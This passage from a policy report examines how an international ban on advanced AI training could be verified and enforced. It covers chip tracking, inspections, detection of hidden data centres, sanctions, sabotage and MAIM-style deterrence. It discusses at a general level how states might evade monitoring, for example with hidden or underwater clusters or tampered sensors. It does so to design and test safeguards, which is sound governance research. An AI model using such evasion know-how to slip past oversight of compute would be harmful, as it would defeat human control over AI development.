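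The greatest weakness of these methods is chip security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had been certified as highly secure. Companies have since improved some products, but they still have a commercial reason to prefer speed to security, and they usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture. If inspectors decided that existing chips were too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

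A cheaper option would be to put a separate security processor next to the AI chip and enclose both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. This processor would not have to be fast, so engineers could concentrate on making it secure. They could also add it to chips already in use, though inspectors would have to find those chips first. It is one of the hardware guarantees that Aarne and Petrie study. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a version for monitoring a chip's location might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

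### When the records do not match

Even an honest operator will sometimes fail a check. A sensor may break, or a technician may replace a chip and forget to update the register. If inspectors ran 3,200 tests on an honest operator, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, they could expect 32 false alarms. They could make the tests less sensitive, but would then miss more real violations.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly demanding responses. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the chips or records in question, and then insist on more intrusive checks for a limited purpose. If they still had doubts, they could impose a partial penalty or demand that the operator temporarily shut down the cluster. Refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation, so a state could not avoid a finding by keeping the inspectors out.

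The MIRI agreement would settle some disputes before training began. An operator planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve it in writing. An international technical body could stop the run later if the model showed worrying abilities. This would give each side strong protection against a disguised violation, but either could obstruct the other's lawful research by refusing to sign. The agreement would therefore need a quick way to challenge a refusal.

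### Inspecting without stealing secrets

Inspectors need to learn whether a state is obeying the rules without learning how to build its AI. Under the MIRI agreement, they would have supervised access to all the code and data for the training runs they had to approve. The site would log what they looked at, and they could not take away data or storage devices. These limits would stop them from stealing a model's weights, which nobody could memorise, but an inspector might well remember a clever training method. Inspections could therefore spread the efficiency gains that the research ban is meant to slow.

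One way to reveal less is to let machines do the checking. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that would rerun the operator's work. The inspectors would supply the chips and make sure nobody tampered with them. The inspected state would control the surrounding building and everything that left it, including radio signals. The only output might be a single word, such as "pass" or "fail".

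Each side would still have to trust the equipment. The inspected state might fear that a sensor was designed for spying or could help someone sabotage the data centre. The inspectors might suspect that the state had altered the sensor to report false readings. Both could agree on one simple, published design, watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. These precautions are practical for a power meter but much harder for an advanced chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of such hardware checks by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

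Recomputation makes this problem worse, because it is most accurate on the same kind of chip that did the original work. American inspectors checking a Chinese data centre might have to rely on Chinese chips, which could contain hidden functions. They could ask the operator to convert its code to run on American chips, but the results would then match less exactly. Simulating the Chinese chips in software would be far too slow for most purposes, and one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

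The boundary device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would not need a processor that both sides trust. Each side would have to trust only its own electronics and the physics of a passive splitter in the optical cable, which would give both sides identical copies of the hashes being sent to the inspectors. The operator could then use its own computers to confirm that the hashes were correct and that nothing else was leaving. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device needed, so that neither could choose the result.

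If inspections leaked military plans or trade secrets, even a government with no wish to build AGI would have a reason to hide chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors do not have to enter those sites. But an armed force that depends on AI would still have to let foreigners monitor the chips it used for planning or intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could also turn verification tools to harmful ends, or use published research on the tools to learn how to evade them.

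### What inspectors could use today

Scher and Thiergart rated the technical readiness of each method and estimated how long it would take to design and introduce. A readiness rating of "high" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year.

| Method | Readiness in 2024 | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
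| Slow connections between pods | High | Under 1 year |
| Power measurements with brief access to code | High | Under 2 years |
| Recomputing samples of training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Confidential Computing secure enough for inspections | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Security processor in a tamper-proof case | Medium | 2–5 years |

These times assume that governments would make an effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The times also count from the start of such an effort, so the methods are not necessarily any closer now, two years after the estimates were made.

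Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods. They found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they considered, but expect that states could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Manufacturing the devices could also take time, because precise measurements might need a sensor or tap for each of several million chips. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise. In the meantime, inspectors could interview staff and encourage whistleblowers, which requires little preparation. Baker and colleagues think this would also make the technical methods harder to defeat, since a state would need engineers to tamper with the equipment and any of them might report it.

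States that wanted an agreement soon would have to make up for immature verification technology by giving inspectors more access. They could count chips, watch data centres, restrict connections and let foreign experts read code under supervision. This might work if both governments feared superintelligence enough to accept the loss of secrecy. Better equipment would let them reveal less, but someone would have to pay to develop and test it before any treaty required it.

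## Finding a secret project in time

Inspectors with full access to every declared data centre could still miss a project in an undeclared one. A ban can survive some cheating if other states find the project before it succeeds. Detection time runs from the violator's first forbidden step until another party has convincing evidence. Detection has to come well before the breakout time ends, so that the other parties have time to act before the system is finished.

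### How long a violator would need

The times in this table are this report's own calculations. They assume each hidden chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier H100 examples. Nobody knows how much compute AGI would take, so the two totals are only illustrations.

| Hidden chips | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Same result, efficiency up 20% a year | Same result, efficiency tripling each year |
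|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 40 years | 11.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 4 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 4.8 months | 4.6 months | 3.9 months |

The last two columns allow for better training methods. Suppose a project would need Y years with the methods it starts with, and its efficiency grows g-fold each year. If it can adopt every improvement at once, it finishes after T years, where

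(g^T − 1) / ln g = Y.

Better training methods help small projects most, because small projects run long enough to benefit from improvements along the way. With 1,000 chips, the larger training run would take 40 years if efficiency stayed constant, but three and a half if it tripled each year. If a research ban held the gain to 20% a year, the run would still take more than 11 years. The ban would give inspectors more time to find the project, as well as slowing the fall in the compute cap.

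Faster chips shorten the times in every row proportionally. A project that began two years later, with methods nine times as efficient and chips three times as fast, could do the larger job on 10,000 chips in 54 days instead of four years. If members tracked all new chips from the factory onward, though, a violator could use only the older chips it had already hidden.

Besides training the model, a violator must prepare a site, test its methods and keep the machines running. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, during a 54-day stretch of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). This extra work lengthens the breakout time and gives other states more chances to notice the project. But a government could do much of it before joining the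 ban, while it was still legal.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that other states have a 5% chance of finding the project in any given month. The chance that they find it within n months is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 5% for a run of 29 days, 60% for 18 months and 91% for four years. Lengthening the breakout time can therefore help a ban as much as better spying.

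A state that is thinking of cheating would compare this chance with what it stands to win and lose. Let G be its gain if the project succeeds and P its loss if others catch it in time, both measured against what it would get by obeying. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pP on average. This is positive only if

p < G / (G + P).

If G is 1 and P is 3, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below 25%. If other states had a 5% chance of detecting a project each month, their cumulative chance would reach 25% after about five and a half months. That would deter the 18-month project but not the 29-day one.

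The result depends heavily on G. In the worked example on racing, a state that saw a 5% risk of catastrophe gained only 0.25 by racing alone instead of joining its rival in restraint. With G at 0.25 and P still at 3, an 8% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A government that expected total victory might put G at 100, and deterring it would then require at least a 97% chance of detection. If the chance were only 25%, the other states would have to threaten a loss of 300. They may have no penalty that large, and if the project succeeded, they might be unable to impose any penalty at all. A government that expects a rival to conquer it will also count its own survival as part of G.

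A state decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Leaders who overrate their secrecy will cheat even if the inspectors are good. But others can still stop a secret project if they find it early enough.

### Looking for missing chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors mainly track chips and their supply chain rather than count on spotting secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, but a data centre could be almost anywhere. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator could split its project among buildings that each look too small to matter.

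*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, is the fullest treatment of the search for hidden chips. It divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third to fail first. They expect governments to manage the other two even if the compute threshold falls a long way. Governments could cut the power to a monitored site and, as a last resort, halt chip production, since only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and TSMC dominates the packaging.

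If all new chips went to monitored sites, inspectors would only have to look for chips made before the agreement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If they all performed like H100s, a million chips could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

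No single violator is likely to hold all of these chips, but one could hold many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests one Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. Knowing who owns chips may therefore not be enough to find them. Researchers using public sources have traced only 15% of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings, though they looked only for large sites.

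Other estimates are more hopeful. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, who describe the same plan, estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. Even so, if inspectors missed 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would remain, and a violator that had all of them could do the larger run in 48 days.

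Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That argument holds under Plan A, in which lawful developers keep working for years with far more chips. Under a ban, no lawful developer would be ahead, so the same hidden cluster could give a violator a long lead. A strict ban therefore needs a more thorough search for secret projects than an agreement that only slows development.

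### Looking for the building

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of this size if nobody tries to hide them, because their cooling equipment stands out. Such a site might fit in a building of only 2,000 square metres, but it would need large chillers or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

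Data centres quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The conclusion that small sites are harder to detect rests on one test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies with better images might do better.

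Electricity records have similar limits. AI chips in continuous use draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 chips, would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers. A violator could also generate its own electricity or refuse to let foreigners see the utility's records.

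Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the probability of finding a site that a state has concealed. They say only that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, and that nobody can rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000. A violator becomes most dangerous in that range, since 10,000 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP within a month. MIRI's stricter limit is 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips would reach in 29 days, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

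A state might hide a project underground. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, but someone has to place the sensors nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could hide a project on the seabed. They think it could power and cool 100,000 H100s underwater but would struggle to repair them, since today's designs require operators to raise a whole sealed pod to replace a failed part. Satellites would be unlikely to detect heat from running pods except in calm, shallow water, but building the pods would be much harder to hide. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills, and the world has about 60 cable-laying ships, most of which other states could track. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underground or disguised site on land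 more likely.

A violator might hide its chips even more effectively inside a declared data centre, where cooling equipment and high electricity use would not raise suspicion. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors compare such buildings with their plans, look for secret rooms, and use satellites to watch for undeclared construction.

*How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips, although developers might pool large numbers of gaming processors instead. It sets aside legal and commercial obstacles and national objections to inspection, any of which could defeat a technically possible search. It also does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what they should do after finding a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge all of these gaps and add that deliberate concealment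 needs much more study.

### Finding people who know

People may be a better source of evidence about a secret project than images of its buildings. The project needs workers to buy the chips, fit out the site, write the code and repair the machines, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which might expose a violation even if the technical methods failed. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

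The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 22% with 50 people and 63% with 200. These figures are invented, and real accomplices are not independent. A government would choose loyal people, keep most of them ignorant of the purpose, and perhaps threaten their families. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A useful whistleblowing programme would need a safe way to contact foreign inspectors and somewhere for the whistleblower to live afterwards.

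Inspectors could question engineers separately and compare their accounts, without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. A well-rehearsed team might still lie successfully. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could also use them against dissidents.

Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's permission. Aarne and Petrie expect them to infiltrate rival agencies, investigate companies that look like fronts, and watch factories that someone could secretly convert into data centres. The agencies might also notice a sudden change in a leading AI researcher's behaviour. Such a change would be hard to interpret just after a ban began, when thousands of researchers would be changing jobs for innocent reasons.

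Evidence from spies is also difficult to share. An agency may refuse to show how it learned of a site because doing so would endanger its source. Other parties then have to trust an accusation made by a rival of the accused. Such accusations can be wrong, as in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

### Challenge inspections

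A challenge inspection could settle such a dispute. One party names a site it suspects, and inspectors go there at short notice. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include a right to such inspections. They class these inspections as a check on monitored sites and do not list them among the ways to find hidden ones. That is partly fair, since inspectors need a suspicion before they know where to go. But without the right to enter undeclared sites, other parties would have no cooperative way to confirm what a satellite image or a defector's story suggests.

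According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and missed major violations. The strongest later systems have had no known major failures. That record is encouraging but limited, because states made at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under those systems, and undetected attempts would not appear in it.

Inspectors can give more notice at a large site than at a small one. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 of the usual eight-chip servers, which would be hard to remove in a day or two, and an empty hall with 10 MW of cooling would look suspicious. A container with 100 chips could leave on a lorry within the hour. Inspections also help honest governments, which can clear themselves by letting inspectors in. A refusal is harder to interpret, since the building might contain a forbidden cluster or an unrelated military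 secret. Inspectors could reduce refusals by letting the host cover sensitive equipment and by looking only for chips, cooling and power.

### False alarms

A search that covers thousands of buildings will wrongly flag many innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres that draw at least 1 MW. Suppose one of 10,000 candidate sites is a secret project, and a test detects a real project 90% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. The test would flag about 100 innocent sites, and the chance that any particular flagged site is the real one would be below 1%.

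Requiring more tests to agree reduces false alarms but makes inspectors more likely to miss the real project. If they act only when two independent tests agree, about one innocent site is still flagged, and a flagged site has a 45% chance of being the real project. If three must agree, that chance rises to almost 99%, but the inspectors catch the real project only 73% of the time. In practice, the tests would often make the same mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, but a cold-storage warehouse has large chillers and a steady electricity load, so it could look suspicious in both.

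False alarms also weaken deterrence. Suppose a state that obeys the ban still has a chance f of suffering the penalty by mistake. Obedience then costs it fP on average, and cheating pays whenever

p < (G + fP) / (G + P).

With G at 1, P at 3 and f at 10%, the detection chance needed to deter a cheat rises from 25% to 32.5%. If inspectors were as likely to accuse an honest state as a cheat, so that p equalled f, cheating would always be the better choice. Heavier penalties make accuracy more important, because an honest state loses more when it is wrongly accused.

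The damage might be worse than the formula suggests. A falsely accused government could conclude that its rival was preparing an excuse to attack or leave the agreement, and start hedging seriously. After repeated false alarms, everyone could also start ignoring them, which would help the next real violator. The gradual responses that Baker and colleagues suggest for failed checks would limit both dangers, but each stage takes time. If a violator with 10,000 chips needs 29 days, a procedure that allows 30 days for a written reply would be too slow.

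No technical standard can determine how much doubt is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in 1963, when they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would require. As an article in War on the Rocks recounts, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it would accept, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection. The parties to an AI ban would have to bargain over a similar number. A small quota of challenge inspections would leave many alarms unresolved, while an unlimited right would let each side visit the other's military bases on a pretext.

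## Stopping a violator without starting a war

After inspectors or spies find a secret project, the other parties still have to stop it before it produces the forbidden system. They can try to persuade the violator to give up, or they can disable its computers. Either way, they need to avoid starting a war, especially if the violator has nuclear weapons.

The "Protective Actions" article in the agreement by Scher and colleagues would let states sabotage or bomb AI projects when milder measures fail. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has nearly the same article and details the steps states should take first.

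### From a complaint to an attack

Under the draft treaty, a state that suspects another of cheating first sends it a complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The Council spends up to 24 hours looking for a consensus before it votes, and the accused state then has another 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Even if everyone met the deadlines, about a week could pass between complaint and inspection. That is quick enough to catch a violator with 10,000 H100s, which would need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, but a violator with 100,000 would need only three days.

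If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. In this draft, the Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides by majority. Scher and colleagues' version requires the United States and China to agree, so the Council could not rule against either of them.

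Sanctions would include trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. Governments can announce them within days, but the damage to an economy usually builds up over months. A small country that imports its chips would have good reason to believe the threat, because the United States and its allies could cut off deliveries with little harm to their own economies. It could still use the chips it already had. Sanctions on China or the United States would be expensive for nearly everyone who imposed them, so either country might expect many governments not to impose them. Another option in the draft is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear programme, as is acknowledged in the draft's notes.

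Parties could also seize chips. This is fairly easy while the chips are on a ship or in a foreign port, but taking them from a data centre requires the host's cooperation or an invasion. The notes include stronger options that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or use the licensed chips described earlier, with several countries having to approve each licence. Such devices could shut down a declared cluster almost at once without hurting anyone, and they would work against a nuclear power as well as a small state. They would not affect a hidden cluster of older chips, and each government would worry that its rival might switch off its legal AI during a crisis.

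A cyberattack needs no vote. One government can decide on it in secret and act quickly, particularly if its hackers are already inside the target's network. States already hack each other, so even a nuclear power would take this threat seriously. But a cyberattack carries some risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that did enough damage.

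Military force is the last resort. Any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could attack the project, whether or not its host had joined the treaty. The attacker would not need the Council's permission, and in an emergency it could skip the earlier steps. It would have to limit harm to civilians and publish a list of its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

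These rules allow a quick response, but they let a state act on its own reading of the evidence, and a later finding that it was wrong would not undo the damage. A state that had just lost a data centre would find it hardest to keep the promise not to retaliate, and a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before one occurs.

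### Would anyone believe the threat?

On the companion site If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the use of force by a coalition of frightened governments. Suppose the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed that any superintelligence would kill them, and all said clearly that they would act in self-defence. A leader who disagreed about the danger would probably still not want to test them. Yudkowsky and Soares want the warnings to be as clear as possible, so that nobody provokes an attack by miscalculation. If a violator responded by escalating, they think saving the human race would justify even a war.

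Most arms control agreements leave such threats implicit. The draft treaty states them openly, on the view that clarity strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to write down limits on the use of force. It cites Iran as a precedent. In June 2025 Israel bombed many Iranian nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow.

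The attacks on Iran make the threat believable against a small state whose facilities others can find, but they are much weaker evidence about a nuclear power, since Iran had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that governments could accept a risk of nuclear escalation if they thought their country's survival was at stake. A threat against a nuclear power may therefore become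 believable only once the danger is obvious, when there may be little time left to carry it out.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the enforcers believe. Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a chance d of ending in disaster. An attack would stop the project with probability k but would start a nuclear war with probability w, and the government considers the war just as bad as the disaster. If it does nothing, its risk is d. If it attacks, its risk is

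w + (1 − w)(1 − k)d.

With k at 80%, a government that sees a 5% chance of disaster should attack only if the risk of war is below about 4%. If it sees a 50% chance, it should accept a risk of up to about 44%. The probabilities are invented, but they show why Yudkowsky and Soares put so much effort into convincing leaders of the danger. If the enforcers are only mildly worried about superintelligence, a nuclear-armed violator can reasonably expect them to back down.

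### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a kind of deterrence that could start before any treaty existed. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

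The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on pre-emption instead of revenge. A rival that felt threatened by the leader's AI project would attack it without waiting for the leader to attack anyone.

Like the case for racing, the argument starts from the premise that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own.

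The next premise is that rivals would take great risks to avoid being dominated. A promise from Washington to use superintelligence peacefully, for example, would not make Russia feel safe. MAIM also assumes that rivals could disrupt the leading AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja describe these projects as easy to spy on and hard to defend, with billions of dollars of equipment in large, hot buildings and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

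Finally, the leading state must prefer slowing down to fighting. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

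These figures are guesses by one researcher, Delaney, who also estimates a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Though he does not say so, his figures imply that if China attacks, there is about a 40% chance of a confrontation that could lead to war.

An attacker would probably start with the least provocative methods, such as hacking or covert sabotage, and move on to missiles only if those failed. Delaney's list of possible steps also includes killing leading AI researchers and, at the extreme, exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck its electronics. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions a much cheaper method, stirring up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

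### Objections to MAIM

Many critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but companies automate their research gradually. A leader could keep taking steps each too small to justify a response, a tactic Wildeford and Delaney call "salami slicing". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a fleet of AIs doing research is about the latest possible warning sign, and that later progress might happen too quickly for anyone to intervene.

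Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. The example offers some support for the argument, but a rival could have other reasons to leave the grid alone, and it has much less to gain from a blackout than from superintelligence.

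MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to justify threatening sabotage. It might have to threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary industry, and the rival would have good reason to resist what amounted to blackmail.

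Sabotage may also be too weak. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips at the start of an 18-month training run, the run would take a little over 20 months. Tampering with the model might achieve even less, because developers save copies and can return to the last good one. In exercises where people played the American and Chinese governments, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it, though MIRI admits that the sample was small.

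A state that cannot stop a project by attacking its computers may threaten wider damage, so that the violator would end up worse off even if the project succeeded. MIRI considers this kind of deterrence less stable than making the project fail. But the prospect of failure alone may not deter a violator. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so apart from the money, it might as well try. Even if sabotage worked four times out of five, a government that put an enormous value on winning could find the one-in-five chance worth taking.

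Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that carries on regardless. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its defiance would show everyone else what it intended. They also doubt that a state would carry on despite such a response. On their account, MAIM gives other states more time and better information, but it does not remove the temptation that Rehman and colleagues describe.

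Wildeford and Delaney think the leader might put its data centres out of reach by burying them or spreading the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to move underground easily, and that doing so would take time the leader could not spare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a case where projects are well protected against hackers and saboteurs but not against missiles. Rivals would then have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

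### Reasons to strike first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for why nuclear powers usually wait. Let V be the value of disarming a rival, π the chance that a first strike destroys all its weapons, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attack. Striking first is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 12 when the chance of success is 90%, or 910 when it is 10%. Submarines and mobile missiles keep π low, so both sides can wait. The paper argues that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate, and that waiting would not protect it. An essay for the Lowy Institute concludes that each side would feel compelled to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before its rival could.

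MAIM is meant to let a state that is behind act before it has lost. But that state has a deadline, because the leader may soon be too strong or too well protected to attack. Rehman and colleagues worry that a nervous government would strike too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

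This reply is fair if the alternative to MAIM is an unrestricted race, but weaker if the alternative is a ban that both sides obey. With no race to blame, a mistaken attack would be a failure of the system meant to keep the peace.

### Could MAIM enforce a ban?

MAIM does not forbid AGI. Two states that kept pace with each other could develop AI for years without either making a bid for dominance. If they eventually built a system that nobody could control, being evenly matched would not protect them. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to manage the risk for some years, until states can verify a more stable arrangement. They see its threats and inspections as "scaffolding" for agreements, since wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

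MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. The threat of attack would then stop anyone from developing advanced AI at all, and MAIM would become a way of enforcing a ban. MIRI notes that Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The Protective Actions in the draft treaty follow the same idea.

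A ban would address some of the objections to MAIM. An undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s is a much clearer trigger than a "bid for dominance", and inspectors could gather evidence before anyone attacked. In turn, MAIM describes how the United States or China might respond if the other cheated and the Council could do nothing.

But the combination has a weakness that neither side of the debate has examined closely. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on today's leading projects being very large, but those projects are large because they have to outpace other large projects. Under a ban, a violator would have no lawful competitors to outpace, so it could work with perhaps 10,000 chips in an ordinary building, which saboteurs would have to find before they could attack.

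### How the threat of attack feeds the regress

Threats of sabotage and force give states a reason to hide their projects, fortify them and finish quickly. Harsher penalties can therefore weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, with a gain of 1 for success and a loss of 3 for getting caught, a 25% chance of detection was enough to deter a cheat. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to about 14%. But if the heavier penalty makes violators hide so well that their chance of getting caught falls from 30% to 12%, it fails to deter them, even though the lighter penalty would have.

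States that obey the ban would react too. *AI Sovereignty* notes that during the Cold War each side kept lists of the other's airfields and missile silos as targets. Data centres that serve the military could now be added. A government that knew its lawful data centres were on a rival's list might bury them only to keep its hospitals and armed forces running, but the rival could easily mistake this for preparation to break the ban.

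Governments might also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. This is a sensible precaution against unprovoked attacks, but a country that had promised to punish every attack on its data centres would be much harder to hold to a ban. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more extreme version, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, strengthen its sites and conceal its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

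The most dangerous effect of threatening missile strikes might be to make people in secret projects hurry. If a project's leaders expected a strike as soon as anyone found them, they would have a reason to skip safety tests even without competitors, so the threat could make the catastrophe it was meant to prevent more likely.

### Making enforcement less provocative

Much of this fear would go away if states that obeyed the ban could be confident that nobody would attack them. A precise limit helps, because a government that keeps its chips in declared sites and lets inspectors in can show it has stayed within the rules. Its rivals would have little excuse to attack and could check for themselves that they didn't need to. If the limit were vague, even an honest government might think it safer to hide its chips.

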